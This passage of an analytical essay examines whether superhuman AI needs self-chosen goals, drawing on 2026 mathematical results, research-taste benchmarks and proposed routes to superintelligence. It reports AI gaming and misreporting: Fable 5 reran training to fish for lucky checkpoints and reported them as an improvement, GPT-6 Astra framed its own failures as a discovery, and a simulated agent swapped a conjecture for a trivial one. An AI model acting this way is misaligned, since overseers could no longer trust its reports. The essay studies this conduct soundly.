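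It is harder to find out how much of the new training people design. "Synthetic" means a machine generated the task, but people may have chosen the subject, written the template and built the grader. "Curated" means a person or a model selected the data. Developers rarely publish the proportions. OpenAI, for instance, kept training its model while the Navier–Stokes agents were running and switched them to a newer version partway through, but its account doesn't describe the training tasks.

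The training claim has gained some ground since 2024, because frontier developers now rely on a growing supply of generated tasks, as Hughes and colleagues recommended. But this does not require the model to decide what it is training for. In the published examples, from AlphaProof to Absolute Zero, people make that decision.

### Do the counterexamples hold?

People had posed every problem years before, so none of these systems had to work out what was worth proving. For problems that someone can state precisely and a verifier can check, these superhuman results refute the claim that superhuman AI requires agents that choose their own goals. Close human steering isn't always necessary either. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

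Defenders of the goal claim can answer that people had already done the hard part. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. People had to doubt that consensus and leave the dominant method for one that looked eccentric, which is consistent with Stanley and Lehman's view. An AI that had to do that decade of work itself might need much more freedom than OpenAI's agents had.

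This is a strong reply, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa mostly used their freedom to choose methods. Like many of their colleagues, they were looking for singularities in fluid equations. An agent with a fixed goal and a free choice of subgoals could in principle do the same. Developers could test this by training a model only on work published before 2013 and giving it the Navier–Stokes problem. If the model solved it, that would show it didn't need the intermediate results that people published later. Failure would show that those results mattered, but developers would need to test a second model, one free to choose its own problems, to find out whether self-set goals could replace them.

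Another reply is that the agents' search was itself open-ended. It probably was, in the limited sense that thousands of agents kept giving one another new and useful ideas for 88 hours. OpenAI also encouraged variety and let ideas move between groups, much as POET moved walkers between obstacle courses. But OpenAI reports no comparison with agents that all followed one approach, so it's unclear how much the variety helped. Even if variety was essential, that would be evidence for open-ended search toward a goal that people chose.

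Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) raised a different worry, that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would spoil it as a source of further advances. Tao had hoped that AI would help to solve it in a way that prepared the next round of progress. The answer itself has little direct practical importance, since engineers and weather forecasters already know the limits of their fluid models well. A system that only answers assigned questions could solve the best ones without producing ideas that lead to further progress.

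People can reduce this danger by asking for an explanation as well as a proof. Experts have already explained the October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are doing the same for 3-SAT. People can assign explanation as a goal too, though no proof checker can test whether an explanation is good.

The strongest objection is that mathematics is a narrow field where results can be checked unusually well. Genewein and colleagues list achievements in other fields, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But tests can quickly catch most failures in these tasks too. The same list includes AI agents that propose new uses for existing drugs, proposals that only slow experiments can properly test.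 Superhuman AI as Hughes and colleagues define it would also have to do well at work like that, and at work where people can't say beforehand what a good result would look like.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The comparison fits the proving of stated theorems, where a checker does what the rules do in a game. It fits the rest of mathematics less well, because somebody has to decide what to ask after a proof, whereas the rules of chess determine when a game is over.

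That decision will become more important as proofs get cheaper. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes effort at several million dollars. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $4 million today would cost about $1,000 in six years. Mathematicians could then afford to attempt nearly every open problem they can list, and they would run short of good problems.

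## Tests of how well AI systems choose research problems

If mathematicians run short of good problems, people or AI systems will have to find new ones. An AI that sets its own goals would speed up research only if it chose worthwhile goals, and so far there is little evidence that AI systems can do this.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Most tests cover only the last two, because they are much easier to score. A computer can measure within minutes whether an experiment improved a model, but it may take years to find out whether a problem was worth solving.

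### Designing experiments for a given problem

TasteVal tests how well AI models work on research problems they are given, so it doesn't measure how well they choose problems. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested proposes experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. This keeps programming skill from being mistaken for research taste. Each run can use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

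A model's score is its compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't accelerated.

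In a variation closer to problem choice, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks and told the models only that a score existed. A researcher with a new problem similarly has to invent a measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score badly.

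Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a language model compare 540 of the AI systems' final submissions with the published literature, and it found no new component in these or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. Of the human submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified one, so none of them had a new component either. The finding therefore doesn't show that models are less inventive than people, because people didn't need to invent anything to do well on these tasks.

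*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave models more choice, though people still set the goal. Owen and Bye asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training language models. Each model had to choose which idea to pursue and had 3,000 hours of chip time. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen.

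Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. It repeated nearly identical training runs, in its own words "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and then reported the lucky results as an improvement.

However, poor ideas were only part of the problem, because newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper also failed to match its results. A model can therefore fail this test even if it knows which idea to pursue, so a low score is weak evidence of bad research taste.

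### Judging research proposals

A more direct test is to ask models which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this for AI safety. A Claude model wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the model being tested has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers scored higher.

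The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%, and guessing would give 50%. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests, scored close to chance.

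Some pairs of proposals in TASTE address the same research question, so the model is choosing an approach. Others address different questions, which is closer to choosing a problem. On 74 pairs that address different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. The headline figure may therefore understate how well models choose between problems.

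The researchers often disagreed with each other, too. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that researchers felt strongly about, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs at least two points apart. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes proposals that divide experts, which will include some of the most valuable ones if Stanley and Lehman are right about stepping stones.

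A score based on agreement with experts also can't show that a model has better taste than they do, because the model would lose a point for correctly rating an unpopular proposal as promising.

Experts can also be wrong about what will work. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, researchers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts, without knowing which were which. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the scores for the model's ideas fell much more than those for the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. The models are now old, but experts probably still misjudge ideas they have seen only on paper.

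*TastyBench* asks models to predict which papers will collect citations fastest, which avoids relying on expert opinion. Frontier models at the time did quite badly. But its developers reasonably suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. A routine paper in a fashionable field can collect citations quickly, while a paper that makes a later breakthrough possible may go unnoticed for years.

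### From idea to finished paper

Some systems choose their own research questions and carry out the work. The best known is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. It proposes ideas, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, runs experiments and writes a paper. In the first version, people supplied starting code for a few areas of machine learning, and an AI reviewer graded the papers.

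The second version, from 2025, did not need the starting code. Sakana submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a major AI conference, and one received scores high enough for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed with the organizers. The papers went through real peer review, but people had given the system a broad topic and chosen which three papers to submit. Workshops also have lower standards than the main conference. The system could find a question good enough for a workshop, at least occasionally, but this is weak evidence of how it would compare with a good scientist over a year.

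*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tests newer agents that also go from an idea to a finished paper. It judges their work with an automated reviewer, a form of peer review that also considers the work behind the paper, and human inspection. It concludes that the automated reviewer cannot be trusted by itself. This is a serious problem for a system that chooses its own questions, because it needs a way to tell whether its last choice was good. The paper also finds that more computing power would not remove the main obstacle.

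The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People assigned the tasks, but some required the model to suggest research directions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

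Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last habit may be the most damaging in a system that sets its own goals, because a system that overrates its own results has no reason to abandon a poor line of research.

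### Good methods for problems people have measured

AI systems look much stronger when people have already defined the problem. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

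People had selected the ten failures and had ways to measure each, so the agents chose the methods but not the problems. A safety team also has to notice failures that nobody has named yet and decide which matter. The study doesn't test that, and the TASTE scores give little reason to expect current models to be good at it.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure suggests how much direction people still provide in practice, but it does not test how well AI chooses research problems. "Steering" could mean choosing the project or correcting a mistake halfway through. A company might also require human involvement as a precaution, even where its models could do without it.

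### What agents do when nobody gives them a task

During its free time on the simulated island, one agent discovered the rock trick in its third hour. In its thirteenth, it chose to test whether a cube thrown in mid-jump would go higher than one thrown from the ground at the same settings, and found that it did. From about the fifteenth hour to the thirtieth, it settled into laying a different pattern on the ground every hour, including a sundial, several stars and the constellation Orion.

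Cloos and colleagues also saw some agents stop working. When the software prompted them to continue, they replied with a single dot and did nothing else.

Nobody had asked these agents to make discoveries, so drawing constellations was not a failure. There may have been little left to discover on a small island with a few objects. But the record shows that an agent capable of running sensible experiments won't necessarily keep choosing to run them. A company that wanted discoveries would have to give such an agent a reason to prefer them, so humans would still be making a choice about its goals.

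### Two readings

These results may mean that AI has made human steering more valuable. Models can now solve famous problems and design some experiments better than experts, but they are bad at choosing what to work on. A person who points such a model at the right problem gets far more from an hour of thought than before. If that is right, developers who keep people in charge of the goals will also get better results.

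The other reading is that problem choice is the ability AI still lacks, and that AI won't become superhuman across a wide range of fields without it. In *Import AI 476*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) supports part of this view. Clark regards creativity as a key variable in how soon AI systems can improve themselves, and thinks recent mathematical breakthroughs and TasteVal show that AI is becoming more creative. But people chose the problems in TasteVal and in the most famous of those breakthroughs, so these results are better evidence of creativity in solving problems than in finding them.

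Current results fit both the view that human steering is enough and the view that AI systems lack a necessary ability to choose problems, because both predict that today's models will do better with human direction. As models become much better at solving problems, people should be able to keep directing them without holding them back if the first view is right, whereas the second implies that progress will increasingly depend on how well and how quickly people choose problems.

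An experiment could test how the method of choosing problems affects research results. Researchers would give copies of the same model equal computing budgets in a field without automatic verifiers, such as biology. Each copy would get its problems in one of four ways: people choose them, the model chooses them, people choose from a list the model drew up, or a lottery picks from all the proposals. After a few years, experts who did not know how each problem was chosen would judge the results. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with stronger models to see how the differences change.

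| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People's choices do best, even as models get stronger | Human steering is enough |
| The model's choices beat people's, but people choosing from its list do just as well | AI needs good taste, but people can keep the final say |
| The model's own choices do best, and its lead grows as models get stronger | Human control over goals is holding AI back |
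| The lottery does as well as anyone | Skill at choosing problems matters less than both readings assume |

A model that is excellent at judging research problems could advise people without having the authority to choose the problems itself. Only the third result on the list would favor self-set goals, and even then a system that people were holding back might outperform every human.

A smaller test could start immediately. Researchers could have AI agents carry out both proposals in each of TASTE's 92 pairs, then ask experts which one produced the more useful result. If each of the projects, at most 184, cost as much as an average Opus 5.5 run on TasteVal ($282), the total would be about $52,000, plus the experts' time. The agents might carry out some good proposals badly, but researchers would still learn whether the experts or the models had better predicted what would work.

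## Routes to superhuman AI that researchers propose

Researchers who propose routes to superhuman AI disagree about how much the AI should choose its own goals. The table places their proposals on the scale of goal autonomy, from degree one, where people choose the goal and the steps, to degree four, where people choose only the starting conditions.

| Route | Degree needed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
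| AI that follows its own interests | Four, perhaps with a human veto | Nobody can foresee which discoveries will lead to others |
| AI that replaces its own purposes | Between three and four | A fixed purpose eventually has nothing left to teach |
| AI that automates AI research | Two so far | Automated methods keep replacing hand-designed ones |
| AI that maximizes a reward | Usually two | In a rich world, even a simple reward demands many abilities |
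| AI that only answers questions | One | Understanding the world doesn't require goals |
| Bounded services and specialists | One or two | Narrow tasks are easier to do well and to limit |

### Superintelligence with its own interests

Stanley holds the strongest version of the claim that superhuman AI must choose its own goals. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he argued that creativity is the most distinctive feature of human intelligence, so a superintelligence must be open-ended too. He said it would have interests rather than fixed targets, and that a system without interests could not be superintelligent.

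Shapira thought that a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have skipped the vacuum tube and built a modern electronic computer at the first attempt. Stanley replied that a superintelligence would have better hypotheses than ours but would still have to test them and discover the stepping stones gradually. He is probably right that it would still need experiments, but a system can run experiments for a goal that people gave it, so the need for them doesn't show that it must have interests of its own.

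Stanley also thinks the risk comes from open-endedness, not optimization. He doubts that a superintelligence would behave like the optimizer described in most warnings, which pursues one goal as far as possible and gathers power along the way. Researchers call this tendency to gather power instrumental convergence, because power helps with almost any goal. In Stanley's view, a superintelligence would have many interests, and extreme measures for one of them, such as enslaving humanity to reach Pluto, would keep it from pursuing the others. He thinks it could still be dangerous, depending on what it found interesting. But he argues that people who prepare for an optimizer will choose the wrong precautions.

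Having many interests may make a system less fanatical about any one project, but it is a poor reason to expect the system to limit the resources it gathers. Genewein and colleagues note that energy and computing hardware are useful for almost any goal. A system with many interests would have at least as much use for them as a system with a single goal.

When Shapira pressed for a policy, Stanley tentatively suggested human approval for big decisions. For example, a superintelligence that wanted half of all available resources for an enormous particle accelerator would have to ask first. A veto gives people less control than choosing the system's goals, because they can only respond to what the system proposes. Still, Stanley evidently thinks a system could accept some limits on its goals and remain superintelligent.

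### The argument that fixed purposes run out

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, an October 2026 paper, includes changing one's purposes in its definition of open-ended intelligence. It also argues that fixed purposes limit learning. Each purpose makes some distinctions important and others irrelevant. An agent that sorts blocks by color and size has no reason to notice their weight, so it stops improving once it has mastered color and size.

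Choosing new goals won't help an agent that can only build them from distinctions it already makes. For example, an agent that distinguishes blocks only by whether they are red and whether they are large can sort them into four kinds. There are 2^4, or 16, possible rules for which kinds to collect. None of them involves weight, so the agent could choose freely among them and never discover that some blocks are heavy.

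The paper derives a more general limit using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. Suppose a million-bit program runs for a billion steps without input. Anyone can reproduce its whole history from the program and the number of steps, which takes only about 30 more bits to write down. The history therefore contains hardly any information that wasn't in the program at the start, even if the program rewrote its goals a thousand times.

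This limit applies whether or not a system chooses its own goals. Getting past it requires outside information, which can come from experiments or people. Even within the limit, a system could do a great deal of superhuman work, especially in mathematics, where new theorems don't require new data.

Even the proposed architecture starts with a purpose that its designers would have to write, which is to construct new purposes whenever the existing ones run out. The paper contrasts this design with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its goal, but only after proving that the change is an improvement by the standards of the old goal. The paper finds that requirement too restrictive for open-ended intelligence, but anyone worried about safety might prefer it because the original goal limits what can replace it.

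### Recursive Superintelligence

Clune and Tim Rocktäschel, a coauthor of Hughes and colleagues' paper, are among the founders of Recursive Superintelligence. The company states that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. This claim is about speed and how the AI develops, not who chooses its goals. The company also states that biological and cultural evolution have no ceiling, but nobody can know that from one history that is still under way.

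Recursive's Richard Socher told TechCrunch, in *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, that the company wants to automate the whole process of proposing, carrying out and checking research ideas, beginning with AI research and eventually extending to the physical world. An AI that did this would choose its own research ideas, but those ideas could still serve a goal that people had set.

The company's first published system works this way. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that receives an objective, proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The system set records on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. People chose all three objectives, so the system is at degree two. A Der Spiegel article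 on self-improving AI (2026) likewise treats self-set goals as a future possibility.

Rocktäschel's main concern suggests a reason to go further. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, he borrows from the writer Stanisław Lem the idea of an "information barrier", a point beyond which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up. People who can't keep up with the answers will probably also struggle to judge which questions to ask next. But an AI that could absorb all this knowledge might also be able to explain the options to them. Patients already choose between treatments without understanding the chemistry, although they depend heavily on an honest doctor.

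In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune warns that open-ended algorithms carry particular risks because they are creative and keep producing surprises. Clune works on them anyway, expecting the benefits to outweigh the risks and believing that someone will build self-improving AI regardless. Clune also hopes to use open-ended search for safety. Rainbow Teaming, for example, generates many different prompts to find ones that make a model misbehave, a goal that people chose for it.

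*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making later ones. Existing studies don't establish that self-improvement can continue without limit or that it reliably accelerates.

### Learning from reward

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that the abilities we associate with intelligence can all arise from maximizing a reward. In a rich enough world, even an odd reward might produce them. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles would have to recognize and handle them, and might go on to study the tides, persuade people to help or start a company to collect pebbles.

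The agent doesn't choose this reward, which evolution supplies to animals and designers supply to machines. Everything else the agent pursues is a subgoal, so the proposal is at degree two. Stanley and Lehman would object that a pebble count is a deceptive objective, because an agent that earns no reward while it studies engineering may never invent a better digging machine. *Reward is Enough* doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't guarantee that an agent would learn within any particular amount of experience.

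Silver and Sutton turned the idea into a more practical program in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human judges limit what an agent can learn, because they won't reward a good strategy if they don't recognize its value. They propose that agents learn instead from measured consequences, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, then adjust the mixture according to how satisfied the user is. The user still sets the goal, but the network helps measure success. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

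Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. According to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written on behalf of Sequoia, one of its investors, the company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining on human data or imitating people. It would learn in "a world built to teach it", so the people who build that world would at least influence what it learns. In reinforcement learning generally, the person training the model sets the reward, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. If Ineffable follows this practice, its agent will learn without human examples but still have a goal set by humans.

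A reward can also produce something close to Stanley's interests. Genewein and colleagues describe "knowledge-seeking" agents, which are rewarded for how much they expect to reduce their own uncertainty. If such an agent considers two theories equally likely, an experiment that settles which is right earns a reward of one bit, and repeating it earns nothing. This is a degree-three system because the designer chooses curiosity as the standard and the agent chooses the questions. Genewein and colleagues expect such agents to favor cooperation because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. But an agent like this might still want Stanley's particle accelerator, and experimental equipment does use up resources.

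### Answers and services instead of agents

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that understands the world but doesn't try to change it. One part generates theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each is. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose one theory has a 70% chance of being true and predicts a 90% chance that a drug works, while the only alternative predicts a 20% chance. The answer would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

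People would choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, so the system needs only degree one. It could still speed up research by estimating which experiment would best distinguish between the theories. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking any action whose estimated probability of causing harm is too high.

Keeping a system this passive may be hard. Genewein and colleagues point out that a machine that answers questions in a persistent world is still an agent, with text as its only action. If its training rewards accurate predictions about the future, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable or to steer users towards easier questions. Stuart Armstrong has suggested scoring the machine only when nobody reads its answer. It then can't improve its score by influencing readers, but people get fewer useful answers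 and need a way to check the unread ones.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes that general superhuman ability could come from a large collection of AI services rather than from one agent with lasting goals. The services could act, but each task would be limited. If a city needed a bridge, one service might propose designs, another test them and a third estimate the costs, each with a limited budget and a deadline. If no suitable service existed, another service could develop one. AI would still speed up the development of better AI, but no single agent would improve itself for its own purposes.

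Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also argue against building one system that does everything. They want AI that can learn to outperform people at any important task, and would measure it by how quickly it learns. Someone has to decide which tasks are important, but the proposal doesn't require the AI to do so.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialization mainly on the grounds that a system with finite resources does better by concentrating them on fewer tasks. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the problems people care about share a lot of structure, so learning one can help with another. The mathematical results of 2026 came largely from general-purpose models, which suggests that breadth hurts performance less than they expect. Their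 proposal could still work with a general model that learns new specialties on request.

### Would agents outcompete tools?

The standard objection to question-answering systems and services is that agents will outcompete them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons. An agent can act immediately, while a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice. An agent can also become more intelligent by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on.

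Genewein and colleagues largely accept the economic half of this argument. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers are under pressure to remove it. They conclude that superhuman performance may not require an agent, but that the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous.

Drexler replies that a service can act quickly within limits people set in advance. A delivery company could set the budget and the area covered, then let AI reroute 10,000 trucks without approving each turn. Bengio and colleagues' system would also keep some of an agent's learning advantage, because it can recommend informative experiments without having a stake in the results. It would still be slower than an agent when a person had to approve each experiment.

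Branwen's argument is therefore quite strong against degree one. The Navier–Stokes agents fit it well, because they chose their own subgoals for 88 hours, faster than any committee could have chosen for them. But the argument offers little support for degree four, since a company that buys AI to run its trucks gains nothing if the AI decides to study astronomy. Competition might still push companies towards degree three if firms that told their AI only to "find profitable businesses" kept beating firms whose directors chose each business.

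### Four pathways and two obstacles

Genewein and colleagues provide the broadest survey. They describe four routes by which AI about as intelligent as a typical person could come to outperform large organizations of experts. These routes can run in parallel.

| Pathway | What would change | Who could choose the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, more data, and larger or more numerous models | People |
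| New paradigms | Different architectures or ways of learning | Depends on the design |
| Groups of agents | AI agents form companies, research teams or markets | People at first, though the group may develop aims of its own |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | People, while they control the measure of progress |

None of the four routes by definition requires an AI to choose its own goals. Scaling might produce superhuman AI even if no single AI became a genius. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. People could assign all of the AI researchers' projects.

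Groups of agents are harder to classify. A fully automated corporation could have aims that differ from those of its agents, much as a human company can keep pursuing growth when few of its employees care about it. People could then lose control of the corporation's goals even though they had assigned a goal to every agent.

The survey also considers intelligence as open-ended search. On this view, prediction is a search through hypotheses and planning is a search through courses of action, so a suitable search should keep improving as computing power grows. The searcher need not choose its own goals. Approximations of AIXI, which the survey includes in this argument, search for ways to earn a reward that comes from outside. Searching every possibility would take far too much computing power, and the assumptions that make a search feasible can also limit what it finds. Genewein and colleagues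 therefore expect progress to need new ideas as well as more computers.

One possible obstacle is the "abstraction barrier", meaning that AI systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. This is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment, and people who started with only that knowledge also needed centuries to reach general relativity.

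If the barrier is real, AI may have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them against the physical world, at the speed of physical experiments. People could assign that work by asking a system to predict what a new instrument will show. In the original argument for the barrier, coauthor Alexander Lerchner is more pessimistic, claiming that computation can't discover fundamentally new concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. If he is right, letting a program choose its own goals won't overcome the barrier, because choosing goals doesn't give it experiences.

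The other obstacle is the "evaluation problem". AI can't improve reliably unless something can measure its performance, which people will find harder to do as AI surpasses them. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents protested, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

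Those agents found a way around their assigned goal, so assigning goals doesn't guarantee control. But an agent with its own goals would also need a reliable way to tell whether it had achieved them. One remedy in the survey is to give AI a broad but measurable goal, such as scientific progress. People would then set the overall purpose while the AI chose which problems to work on, though feedback would be slow and noisy.

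### Why opinions and investments are weak evidence

Stanley, Silver, Bengio and Drexler have thought about these questions for years, and they recommend very different systems. Many of the experts favor methods they helped develop. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, favors reinforcement learning, while Clune and Rocktäschel worked on open-ended algorithms before founding a company to build them. Their experience makes their arguments worth studying, but nobody has yet built superhuman AI, so it is not yet clear whose judgement is best.

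Investment mostly shows that someone sees a chance of a large profit. Kahn reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Ignoring later dilution and the time value of money, investors would break even on average if the company had a 1 in 20 chance of being worth $100 billion and was otherwise worthless. So they can invest without believing that the company's route will probably work, let alone that every other route will fail.

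Recursive launched with $650 million and later agreed to a $410 million collaboration with Amazon's cloud business, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. This will pay for larger experiments, whose results could be much better evidence than the funding itself. Ineffable's results may take longer. FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's first public result is early 2028, and FutureSearch expects it to come from games or simulated environments, according to *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*
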